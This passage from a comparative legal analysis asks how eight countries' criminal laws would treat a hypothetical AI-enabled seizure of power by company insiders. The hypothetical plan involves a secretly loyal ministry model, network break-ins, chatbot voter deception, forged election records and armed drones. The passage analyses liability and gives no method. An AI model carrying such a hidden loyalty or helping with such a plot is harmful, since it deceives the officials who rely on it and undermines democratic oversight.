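Section 83.4, on interference with political rights and duties, covers force, intimidation or "threats of any kind" that interfere with a democratic right or duty under federal law. The maximum sentence is three years. The section would probably apply to an executive who threatened to expose a senator's affair unless the senator changed a vote. American federal law does not clearly punish that conduct.

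In Australia, committing a terrorist act and preparing for one each carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The definition of a terrorist act covers serious interference with an electronic system, such as a financial system or one that delivers essential government services. The offender must intend to advance a political, religious or ideological cause, and to coerce a government, influence it by intimidation or intimidate the public. When activists opposed to internet censorship knocked government websites offline in 2010, prosecutors treated the attack as ordinary computer crime rather than terrorism.

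Juries acquitted all 13 men tried for high treason after the Eureka Stockade, a miners' uprising in Victoria in 1854, and treason and treachery charges have been very rare since. The 2018 sabotage offences appear to have led to no reported convictions. Terrorism charges are much more common. Phillip Galea, a far-right extremist with no link to a foreign state or group, was sentenced to 12 years in prison in 2020 for planning to bomb left-wing meeting places in Melbourne.

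### The worked case under the British definition

Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000 requires the defendant to use or threaten one of five kinds of action: serious violence, serious damage to property, endangering life, creating a serious risk to public health or safety, or conduct designed to seriously interfere with or disrupt an electronic system. The action must be designed to influence the government or intimidate the public, and its purpose must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. According to the official notes to the Act, the action need not be violent in itself.

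The first two requirements apply to the five steps as follows. No court has ruled on comparable facts, so these are predictions.

| Step | Is it a listed action? | Is it designed to influence the government? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden loyalty in a ministry's model | Arguable, if the model seriously corrupts the ministry's systems | Yes, if it is meant to steer ministers' decisions |
| 2. Breaking into networks | Locking accounts is; copying files is not | Yes, if the insiders make a demand; otherwise arguable |
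| 3. Lies to voters, threats to officials | Lies are not; threats of serious violence are | Threats to ministers are |
| 4. False election records | Probably, if the insiders seriously corrupt an official database | Doubtful |
| 5. Armed drones | Yes | No need to prove it if they use firearms or explosives |

The second requirement may not be met, because the insiders want to replace the government and a defence lawyer could argue that this is different from influencing it. That argument fails if the insiders shut down the Treasury and demand that the prime minister resign. It is stronger if they secretly falsify an election result, because they are then choosing the next government without trying to change what the present one does. But "influence" is broad enough that a British court could find that a model influences the government by quietly distorting the advice that reaches ministers.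 Australian prosecutors must prove coercion or intimidation.

The number of people who took part has not affected the analysis so far, so the results are the same for both versions of the worked case. They can differ on the third requirement, that the act be meant to advance a cause. Even an attack with explosives is not terrorism without one, and the executive may simply want power.

In *'Cause' in the Terrorism Act 2000*, Hall and the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2025) argue that a cause must be more than personal. It must be something that other people could adopt, and it must rest on ideals or values. A person whose every act serves the goal of becoming prime minister would, in their view, have a personal ambition rather than a cause. If a court agreed, a lone executive who wanted only to rule would not be a terrorist, even if the drones attacked Parliament.

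Their paper does not bind judges, who could disagree with it. Who governs the country is a political question, and Parliament can hardly have meant to treat a would-be dictator more leniently than a sincere fanatic. But the Act requires a political *cause*, whereas an earlier British definition referred to violence for political "ends". Hall and Cassam found no explanation for the change. Seizing office is a political end, so the older wording would have covered the executive. Canada's definition would too, because it refers to a political "purpose, objective or cause". Australia's definition uses only "cause", so it has the same problem as Britain's.

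Few executives would admit to wanting power for its own sake. An executive who believes that AI should replace elected government has a cause on Hall and Cassam's account, even if nobody else shares it yet, because others could come to share it. They regard a manifesto as strong evidence of a cause, so an executive who had published essays on the subject would be easier to convict than one who had written nothing.

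The first version is easier for prosecutors because they can examine the motives of three people. Hall and Cassam accept that a person can advance a cause without believing in it, as a mercenary does, provided someone is committed to it. If the two engineers think they are saving the country from incompetent politicians, a cynical executive who uses their belief to carry out the plot could be advancing their cause. If all three only expect to become rich and powerful, they are no more terrorists than the lone executive is.

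The definition may also become narrower. Hall said in his last annual report that no legal authority explains what "serious damage to property" means (Tabahriti, 2026, *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech*). The Independent reported in November 2025 that an independent commission had proposed limiting that part of the definition to acts that seriously endanger life, national security or public safety, or that involve arson, explosives or firearms. The narrower definition would still cover armed drones.

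The missing cause would matter most if the police stopped a lone executive before an attack. Although prosecutors could charge murder or the section 3ZA offence after an attack regardless of motive, at this earlier stage they could not charge the executive with preparing terrorist acts. Conspiracy would need a second person, and the English law of attempt excludes acts that are "merely preparatory". In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025) recommended that the government consider a new offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive. Without such a law, prosecutors could charge the executive with possessing explosives or making hacking tools, but the offence in the disused Act of 1848 would describe the plan best.

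## How do other democracies punish attempts to overthrow the government?

Unlike American prosecutors, Brazilian prosecutors can charge someone with a coup, under Article 359-M of the Criminal Code, headed *Golpe de Estado* (coup d'état). Germany, France, South Korea, Spain and Peru also have crimes that centre on overthrowing the government or endangering the constitutional order. All six countries require violence, a threat or an uprising in addition to that aim. As with Britain, Canada and Australia, the comparison assumes the worked case takes place in each country.

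| Country | Means required | Is preparation a crime? | Can one person commit the main crime? | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, §§ 81 and 83 | Force or threat of force | Yes, 1 to 10 years | Yes | Life, or at least 10 years |
| France, Arts. 412-1 to 412-3 | Violence capable of endangering the Republic's institutions | Only a plot between several people, up to 10 years | Yes, except for an insurrection, which needs collective violence | Up to 30 years; life for leading an insurrection |
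| Brazil, Arts. 359-L and 359-M | Violence or serious threat | No, but an attempt counts as the full crime | Yes | 4 to 8 years for abolishing the democratic order; 4 to 12 for a coup |
| South Korea, Art. 87 | Violent uprising | Yes, at least 3 years | Probably not | Life or death for the leader |
| Spain, Art. 472 | Violent and public uprising | Conspiracy and incitement, with a reduced term | No | 15 to 25 years for leaders; up to 30 if the rebels use weapons |
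| Peru, Art. 346 | Armed uprising | Conspiracy of two or more, up to half the maximum for rebellion | Doubtful | 10 to 20 years |

Suppose the insiders surround parliament with unloaded drones and demand that the government resign. Whether that amounts to force is an open question in the United States, and an American court might find that it does not. A German court would not need to find that the insiders used force, because German law also covers a "threat of force." Even a bluff counts as a threat there if the offender intends the victim to take it seriously.

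French law has a stricter violence requirement, but a lone bomber can commit an *attentat* (attack) under Article 412-1 if the violence could endanger the Republic's institutions. The maximum sentence is 30 years, or life for an offender who holds public authority, so a company executive would face up to 30 years. A plot under Article 412-2 requires an agreement between several people and at least one act to carry it out. A participant who reports the plot before a prosecution begins and helps to identify the others escapes punishment for it, which gives an engineer involved in the plot a strong reason to report it.

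Of these six countries, France also has the law that most closely fits a hidden loyalty. Article 411-9, on sabotage, covers introducing defects into a data-processing system when this is liable to harm the nation's fundamental interests, which include the republican form of its institutions. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or 20 if the offender meant to serve a foreign power. The basic offence requires no foreign link, violence or accomplice. A model that secretly obeys its maker instead of the ministry using it could well count as defective, though no French court seems to have ruled on anything similar.

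### When nobody rises up in arms

In October 2019 Spain's Supreme Court ruled in the case of twelve Catalan leaders tried over the 2017 independence referendum, which they had held in defiance of the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors accused nine of them of rebellion and sought a 25-year sentence for Oriol Junqueras, the former vice-president of Catalonia. There had been some violence. Crowds had hemmed in court officials who were searching a government building in Barcelona, and on the day of the vote people had blocked the police at polling stations.

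The judges accepted this but acquitted all nine of rebellion. They held that rebels must intend to achieve their goal through violence, so incidental violence is not enough, and that the violence must be capable of achieving that goal. The Catalan leaders had no force that could have detached the region from Spain, the state never lost control, and a few court orders and the suspension of home rule ended the affair. The judges concluded that the leaders knew this and were really trying to push Madrid into negotiating.

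The court instead convicted the nine of sedition, a public and tumultuous rising to obstruct the law, and sentenced them to between nine and 13 years in prison. The government pardoned them in 2021, freeing them from prison. Parliament then replaced sedition, from January 2023, with a wider offence of aggravated public disorder, which carries a maximum of five years.

The requirement that violence be the means of success would help insiders who rely on forged results. If one of them knocks down a guard while stealing a password, that is violence, but it is not how they intend to take power. The requirement would not help insiders whose drones can hold parliament captive. In 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led some 200 armed civil guards into the Spanish parliament, where they fired into the ceiling and held the deputies overnight. Nobody died, and the courts still gave the leaders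 30 years for military rebellion. Three insiders could also argue that a few people at keyboards are not a public uprising. The old sedition offence would not have covered them, because it required a tumult.

Peru's rebellion law is narrower still, since it applies to someone who "rises up in arms". On 7 December 2022 President Pedro Castillo, facing an impeachment vote, announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The army and police refused to follow him. Congress removed him within hours, and his bodyguards arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy.

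Prosecutors sought 34 years in prison for Castillo, mainly for rebellion. In November 2025 a chamber of the Supreme Court convicted him of conspiracy to commit rebellion instead, because there had been no armed uprising. It sentenced him to 11 years, five months and 15 days (Gestión, *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena*, 2026). That is more than half the maximum for rebellion, but Peruvian law lets judges go up to a third higher when the offender has abused a public office.

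Castillo's conviction may be overturned. In July 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a petition to annul the proceedings, according to Gestión's *TC rechaza recurso que buscaba anular proceso a Pedro Castillo* (2026), but in October another chamber of the Supreme Court agreed to hear his appeal. Romero Calle's *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente* (2026) reported that the judges saw a serious flaw in the trial, because it was unclear whether the crime was rebellion or conspiracy, and that they might order a new trial. The court had not ruled by 9 November, according to The Rio Times' *Peru Court Reportedly May Void Coup Verdict* (2026). On 18 November, Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) described the appeal as delayed, with two of Castillo's former ministers free until the court confirms their sentences.

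An executive who seized the state broadcaster and declared a new government without armed support would be doing something similar to what Castillo did in his speech. On the trial court's reading, that would not be rebellion in Peru. If the executive and the two engineers had agreed to an armed rising, all three could be guilty of conspiracy, with a maximum of ten years because none of them holds office. An executive who acted alone would not be guilty of conspiracy either.

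### Presidents with soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent armed soldiers and police to blockade the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree, which ended within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. In February 2026, a Seoul court convicted him of leading a rebellion and sentenced him to life in prison.

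Yoon appealed, and the appeal was still open in July (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). That month the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, now final, for bypassing members of his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest.

The life sentence shows that a failed rebellion of a few hours can bring one of the heaviest penalties in the code. But Article 87 punishes an uprising, and Yoon had an army to carry one out. When South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan in 1997, it described an uprising as violence or threats by a group of people, strong enough to disturb the peace of a region. A swarm of drones can easily cause that much disturbance, but it is not a group of people. A lone executive in Seoul who used one could therefore argue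 that the statute does not apply, much as one in Washington could by relying on Marshall's "assemblage of men".

The 1997 judgment makes it easier to convict insiders who forge orders, because it held that someone who aims to subvert the constitution can commit rebellion through people who do not share that aim, such as soldiers obeying commands. If an executive used an AI system to imitate the defence minister and send a battalion to the National Assembly, the soldiers would count as the group the offence requires, even though only the executive had the required purpose. The judgment largely answers whether unwitting participants can make up that group, a question that American treason law leaves open.

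South Korea also punishes those who prepare, plot or incite a rebellion, but a conspiracy conviction requires a definite agreement. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of Lee Seok-ki, a left-wing lawmaker who had told about 130 supporters to get ready to attack infrastructure if war broke out with the North. The court found no such agreement, much as the American judge had found none in the Hutaree case, but it upheld his conviction for incitement. He served most of a nine-year sentence.

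Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. According to the Supreme Court's findings, he and his circle had already spent more than a year discrediting the voting machines. They then drafted a decree to overturn the result and pressed the heads of the armed forces to support it. Some plotters planned to kill the president-elect, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and the judge Alexandre de Moraes. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court.

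In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of attempting a coup, attempting to abolish the democratic order, belonging to an armed criminal organisation and two property offences. It sentenced him to 27 years and three months (Martins, *Lei da Dosimetria*, 2026). As president in 2021, Bolsonaro had signed the law that created the first two offences, which were the main charges against him (Congresso Nacional, *Lei nº 14.197, de 1º de setembro de 2021*, 2021).

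That sentence will probably get shorter. Congress overrode Lula's veto to pass *Lei nº 15.402, de 8 de maio de 2026*, which bars judges from adding the terms for the two coup crimes when both arise from the same events. Judges must instead take the heavier sentence and raise it by between a sixth and a half. The law also lets first offenders convicted of these crimes move to a less strict prison regime after serving a sixth of the term instead of a quarter.

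A left-wing party and the Brazilian Press Association challenged the law. The justices are voting online from 4 to 15 December 2026 (Silva, *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms*, 2026), and a majority had voted to uphold it by 6 December (The Straits Times, *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how much the law will shorten the sentence of Bolsonaro, who is under house arrest. The panel had given him eight years and two months for the coup and six and a half years for the attack on the democratic order. By simple arithmetic, the new rule would reduce his total sentence to between 22 and 25 years.

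Justice Luiz Fux's dissent matters as much as the verdict for company insiders. He voted to acquit Bolsonaro, partly because he thought the plotting had never got beyond preparation, which Articles 359-L and 359-M do not punish. The majority treated the whole campaign as one attempt that ended in the riot. That view is easier to accept for a president, who can start a coup by giving an order to a general, than for a company executive who orders a training run. Because an executive has no decree to sign or generals to summon, a Brazilian court would have to find the beginning of the attempt elsewhere, most naturally in what the executive did with the drones.

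### Plotters without an army

The Brazilian articles also apply to people who are not in power. Under them, the Supreme Court has convicted hundreds of the 8 January rioters, almost none of whom held office. The first person convicted, a former water company employee, Aécio Lúcio Costa Pereira, was sentenced to 17 years in 2023. The judges reasoned that in a crime committed by a crowd, each person who knowingly joins is responsible for what the crowd does, so prosecutors did not have to prove who broke what.

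The 2026 law cuts sentences by one third to two thirds for people who commit these crimes as part of a crowd, unless they led or financed it. The three insiders could not expect that reduction, because they are too few to count as a crowd and the executive both leads and finances the attempt.

The rioters, though, could never have governed Brazil themselves, and most seem to have hoped that the army would intervene. The German group around Heinrich XIII, Prince Reuss, a property developer from an old noble family, is closer to the worked case because its members allegedly meant to take power themselves. About 3,000 police officers took part in raids against it in December 2022. CeMAS's *Patriotische Union (Gruppe Reuß)*, an entry in a German research centre's database of right-wing terrorism, summarises the allegations. From August 2021 the group planned to enter the parliament building in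 Berlin with an armed unit, arrest members of parliament and install a government with Reuss as head of state. It had half a million euros, around 380 firearms and at least 148,000 rounds or ammunition parts, and it made members sign confidentiality agreements.

The group had some inside knowledge but controlled no part of the state. One defendant was a Berlin judge who had sat in parliament and knew the building. Several were former soldiers, including the retired lieutenant colonel who allegedly ran the "military arm". The group was waiting for a signal from the "Alliance", a nonexistent secret international society.

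Federal prosecutors charged the leading members with belonging to a terrorist organisation and with preparing high treason under § 83. They did not charge high treason itself, because nobody had tried to enter the parliament. One man is also charged with attempted murder for shooting at officers during a later search. Courts in Frankfurt, Stuttgart and Munich have been hearing the cases since 2024, and Stuttgart Zeitung's *Reichsbürger vor Gericht* describes their length as a challenge for the justice system. In July 2026 a former special-forces soldier blamed his co-defendants in testimony to the Frankfurt court, and Tornau (2026), in *Reichsbürger-Prozess in Frankfurt*, thought he had incriminated himself by doing so. CeMAS still listed the case at the indictment stage on 1 December 2026.

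The Reuss case has not reached a verdict, so it shows only what German prosecutors are willing to charge. In a smaller case, a court in Koblenz convicted five members of a group called the United Patriots in March 2025. They had wanted to sabotage the power grid and black out the country, kidnap the health minister, and replace the government. Their offences included preparing high treason, and their sentences ran from two years and ten months to eight years. The court convicted them even though none had any prospect of running Germany, so it would treat an AI company's chief executive who tried to seize power at least as seriously.

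The defence in the Reuss trials can point out that the plan depended on an imaginary ally. Insiders at an AI company could not say the same of a plan that used real models and drones. They would also be more likely to keep a secret than a group of 95 suspects. Investigators came across the Reuss group while watching a member of the United Patriots whom the group had tried to recruit, and a plot that relied on AI systems would need far fewer recruits.

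### The worked case in Germany

If the drones attack the German parliament, the insiders have used force, and § 81 applies to anyone who "undertakes" to change the constitutional order by force. In German law an undertaking includes an attempt, so the insiders are guilty even if the attack fails. A person acting alone can also commit the crime, so the lone executive in the second version is guilty of the same offense as the three insiders in the first. The minimum sentence is ten years unless the court finds the case less serious.

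The executive's best defence would be that the plan did not aim to change the constitutional order, which is what § 81 protects. German lawyers distinguish that order from the people who hold office. If the executive kept the constitution but surrounded parliament with drones and forced its members to elect a new chancellor, the defence could argue that only the chancellor had changed. A court would probably answthat a government which parliament cannot freely choose or dismiss is a different constitutional order. If the court accepted the defence, prosecutors could still use § 105, which carries one to ten years in prison for using force or threats of force to make parliament or the government act in a particular way.

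German law deals much better than American law with an executive whom the police arrest the day before the attack. Section 83 covers anyone who "prepares a specific high treasonous undertaking" and does not mention an accomplice. To be specific, the plan must have a settled target, method and rough timing, but the executive need not be close to carrying it out. Buying the drones would be enough, and so would training the model that is to blind the parliament's defences, if prosecutors could prove what the model was for. Giving a model a general hidden loyalty, without a plan to use it, would not be specific enough.

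Prosecutors could also charge the three insiders with forming a terrorist organisation, but not the lone executive, because German law requires more than two members. A court may choose not to punish a plotter for the preparation if they abandon the plan and remove the danger.

Without drones, the plot meets the same obstacle as under US law, because a stolen password is not obviously force and a hidden loyalty is not a threat to anyone. German courts, however, have debated the meaning of "force" for somewhat longer. In the 1950s the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a general strike could be force for the purposes of high treason, even though strikers may not touch anyone. In 1983, in a case about a blockade of Frankfurt airport, it asked whether the pressure was so great that a responsible government could feel compelled to give in. Under that test, insiders who shut down the power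 grid and demand that the chancellor resign have probably coerced the government under § 105.

In 1995, however, the Constitutional Court read "force" more narrowly. It held that demonstrators who merely sat down in front of vehicles had not used force, because stretching the word that far left people without fair warning of what was criminal. Insiders who silently lock officials out of their accounts and demand nothing would rely on that ruling and probably win.

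They would still face other charges, and a person acting alone can commit all of these:

- **Election records (step 4).** Section 107a punishes anyone who brings about an incorrect election result or falsifies the result, with up to five years in prison.
- **False voting instructions (step 3).** Section 108a covers deception that makes people fail to vote, or cast an invalid vote, against their will. The maximum is two years. An executive whose chatbot told opponents to vote by text message would be guilty in Germany without a co-conspirator, which is the gap in American federal law.
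- **Shutting down security agencies (step 2).** Section 88 covers sabotage that stops an agency responsible for public safety from working, if the offender means to support efforts against constitutional principles. It expressly applies to individuals, and the maximum is five years.
- **A defective military model (step 1).** Section 109e covers knowingly supplying defective military equipment and thereby endangering national security, usually with up to five years. Whether software counts as equipment is open, as it is under the American sabotage statute.

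German law also covers the blackmail that American federal law does not. Section 106, reproduced by the United Nations crime office (UNODC, 2019), protects the president and individual members of parliament and government. It requires only a "threat of serious harm", and harm to a reputation can qualify. An executive who threatens to publish a minister's private messages unless she changes her vote faces up to five years in prison, or ten in an especially serious case.

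The draft bill *RefE Schutz des Gemeinwesens (2026)* would extend these sections to European institutions and local decision-makers. An earlier bill from the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, goes further. *Drucksache 489/25 (Beschluss)* (2025) would also cover subtler ways of influencing officials that fall short of deliberate coercion. This could matter if an AI system wears officials down with pressure but never makes a clear demand.

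### The worked case in Brazil

A drone attack on Congress in Brasília would fall under both coup articles, regardless of how many people planned it. Article 359-M covers deposing the "legitimately constituted" government, so an executive could not argue in defense that the constitution would have survived. Under the 2026 law, the two crimes together could bring up to 18 years in prison, the 12-year maximum for a coup increased by half. Judges would add separate terms for any deaths.

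Drones that surround Congress without firing would count as a "serious threat" under Brazilian law. Blackmail might too, because Brazilian courts do not limit the term to physical harm. In a 2017 extortion case, the Superior Court of Justice, the final court for most questions of federal criminal law, accepted that even a threat of spiritual harm could be serious enough if the victim believed it. If the executive used stolen secrets to force the president and most of the cabinet to resign, prosecutors could argue that this was a coup by serious threat, an argument the American sedition statute does not allow. No court has decided such a case, and a judge might respond that a crime against the whole state requires a graver threat than extortion does.

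Brazil is much weaker than Germany before an attack begins. Its code does not generally punish preparation, so if the police found the drones still in their crates, the outcome would depend on how many people were involved:

- A lone executive has committed no coup offence and would probably face only weapons charges. The anti-terrorism law does punish preparation, but it requires a motive such as xenophobia or religious prejudice, which a wish to rule is not.
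- Three insiders could be guilty of criminal association, which needs at least three people who join together to commit crimes. The usual maximum is three years, or four and a half if the group is armed.
- A fourth member would allow a charge of criminal organisation, with three to eight years and more for an armed group. This was one of the heaviest parts of Bolsonaro's sentence.

An AI agent would almost certainly not count as the fourth member, since both laws refer to people. Prosecutors could try to avoid the problem by following the majority's reasoning in the Bolsonaro case and treating the hidden loyalty, the break-ins and the drones as one continuous attempt. They would be more likely to succeed if the insiders had already threatened somebody.

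Neither coup article applies to a plot that relies on deceit alone, because a disloyal model and a forged record involve no violence or threat. The 2021 law also contains two offences that require neither. One of them, Article 359-N, sets a prison term of three to six years for anyone who disrupts an election or the count by breaching the security of the electronic voting system. Brazil votes almost entirely by machine, so this covers the most direct way of falsifying a result there. It does not clearly cover forging paperwork without tampering with the machines.

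Article 359-R sets a prison term of two to eight years for destroying or disabling facilities or services intended for national defence with the aim of abolishing the democratic order. If the insiders lock every officer out of the defence ministry's network for that purpose, they have arguably disabled a defence service, and a court would not need to decide whether typing a command is force. An executive acting alone can commit either offence. If a model gave the ministry slanted advice but disabled nothing, neither offence would apply.
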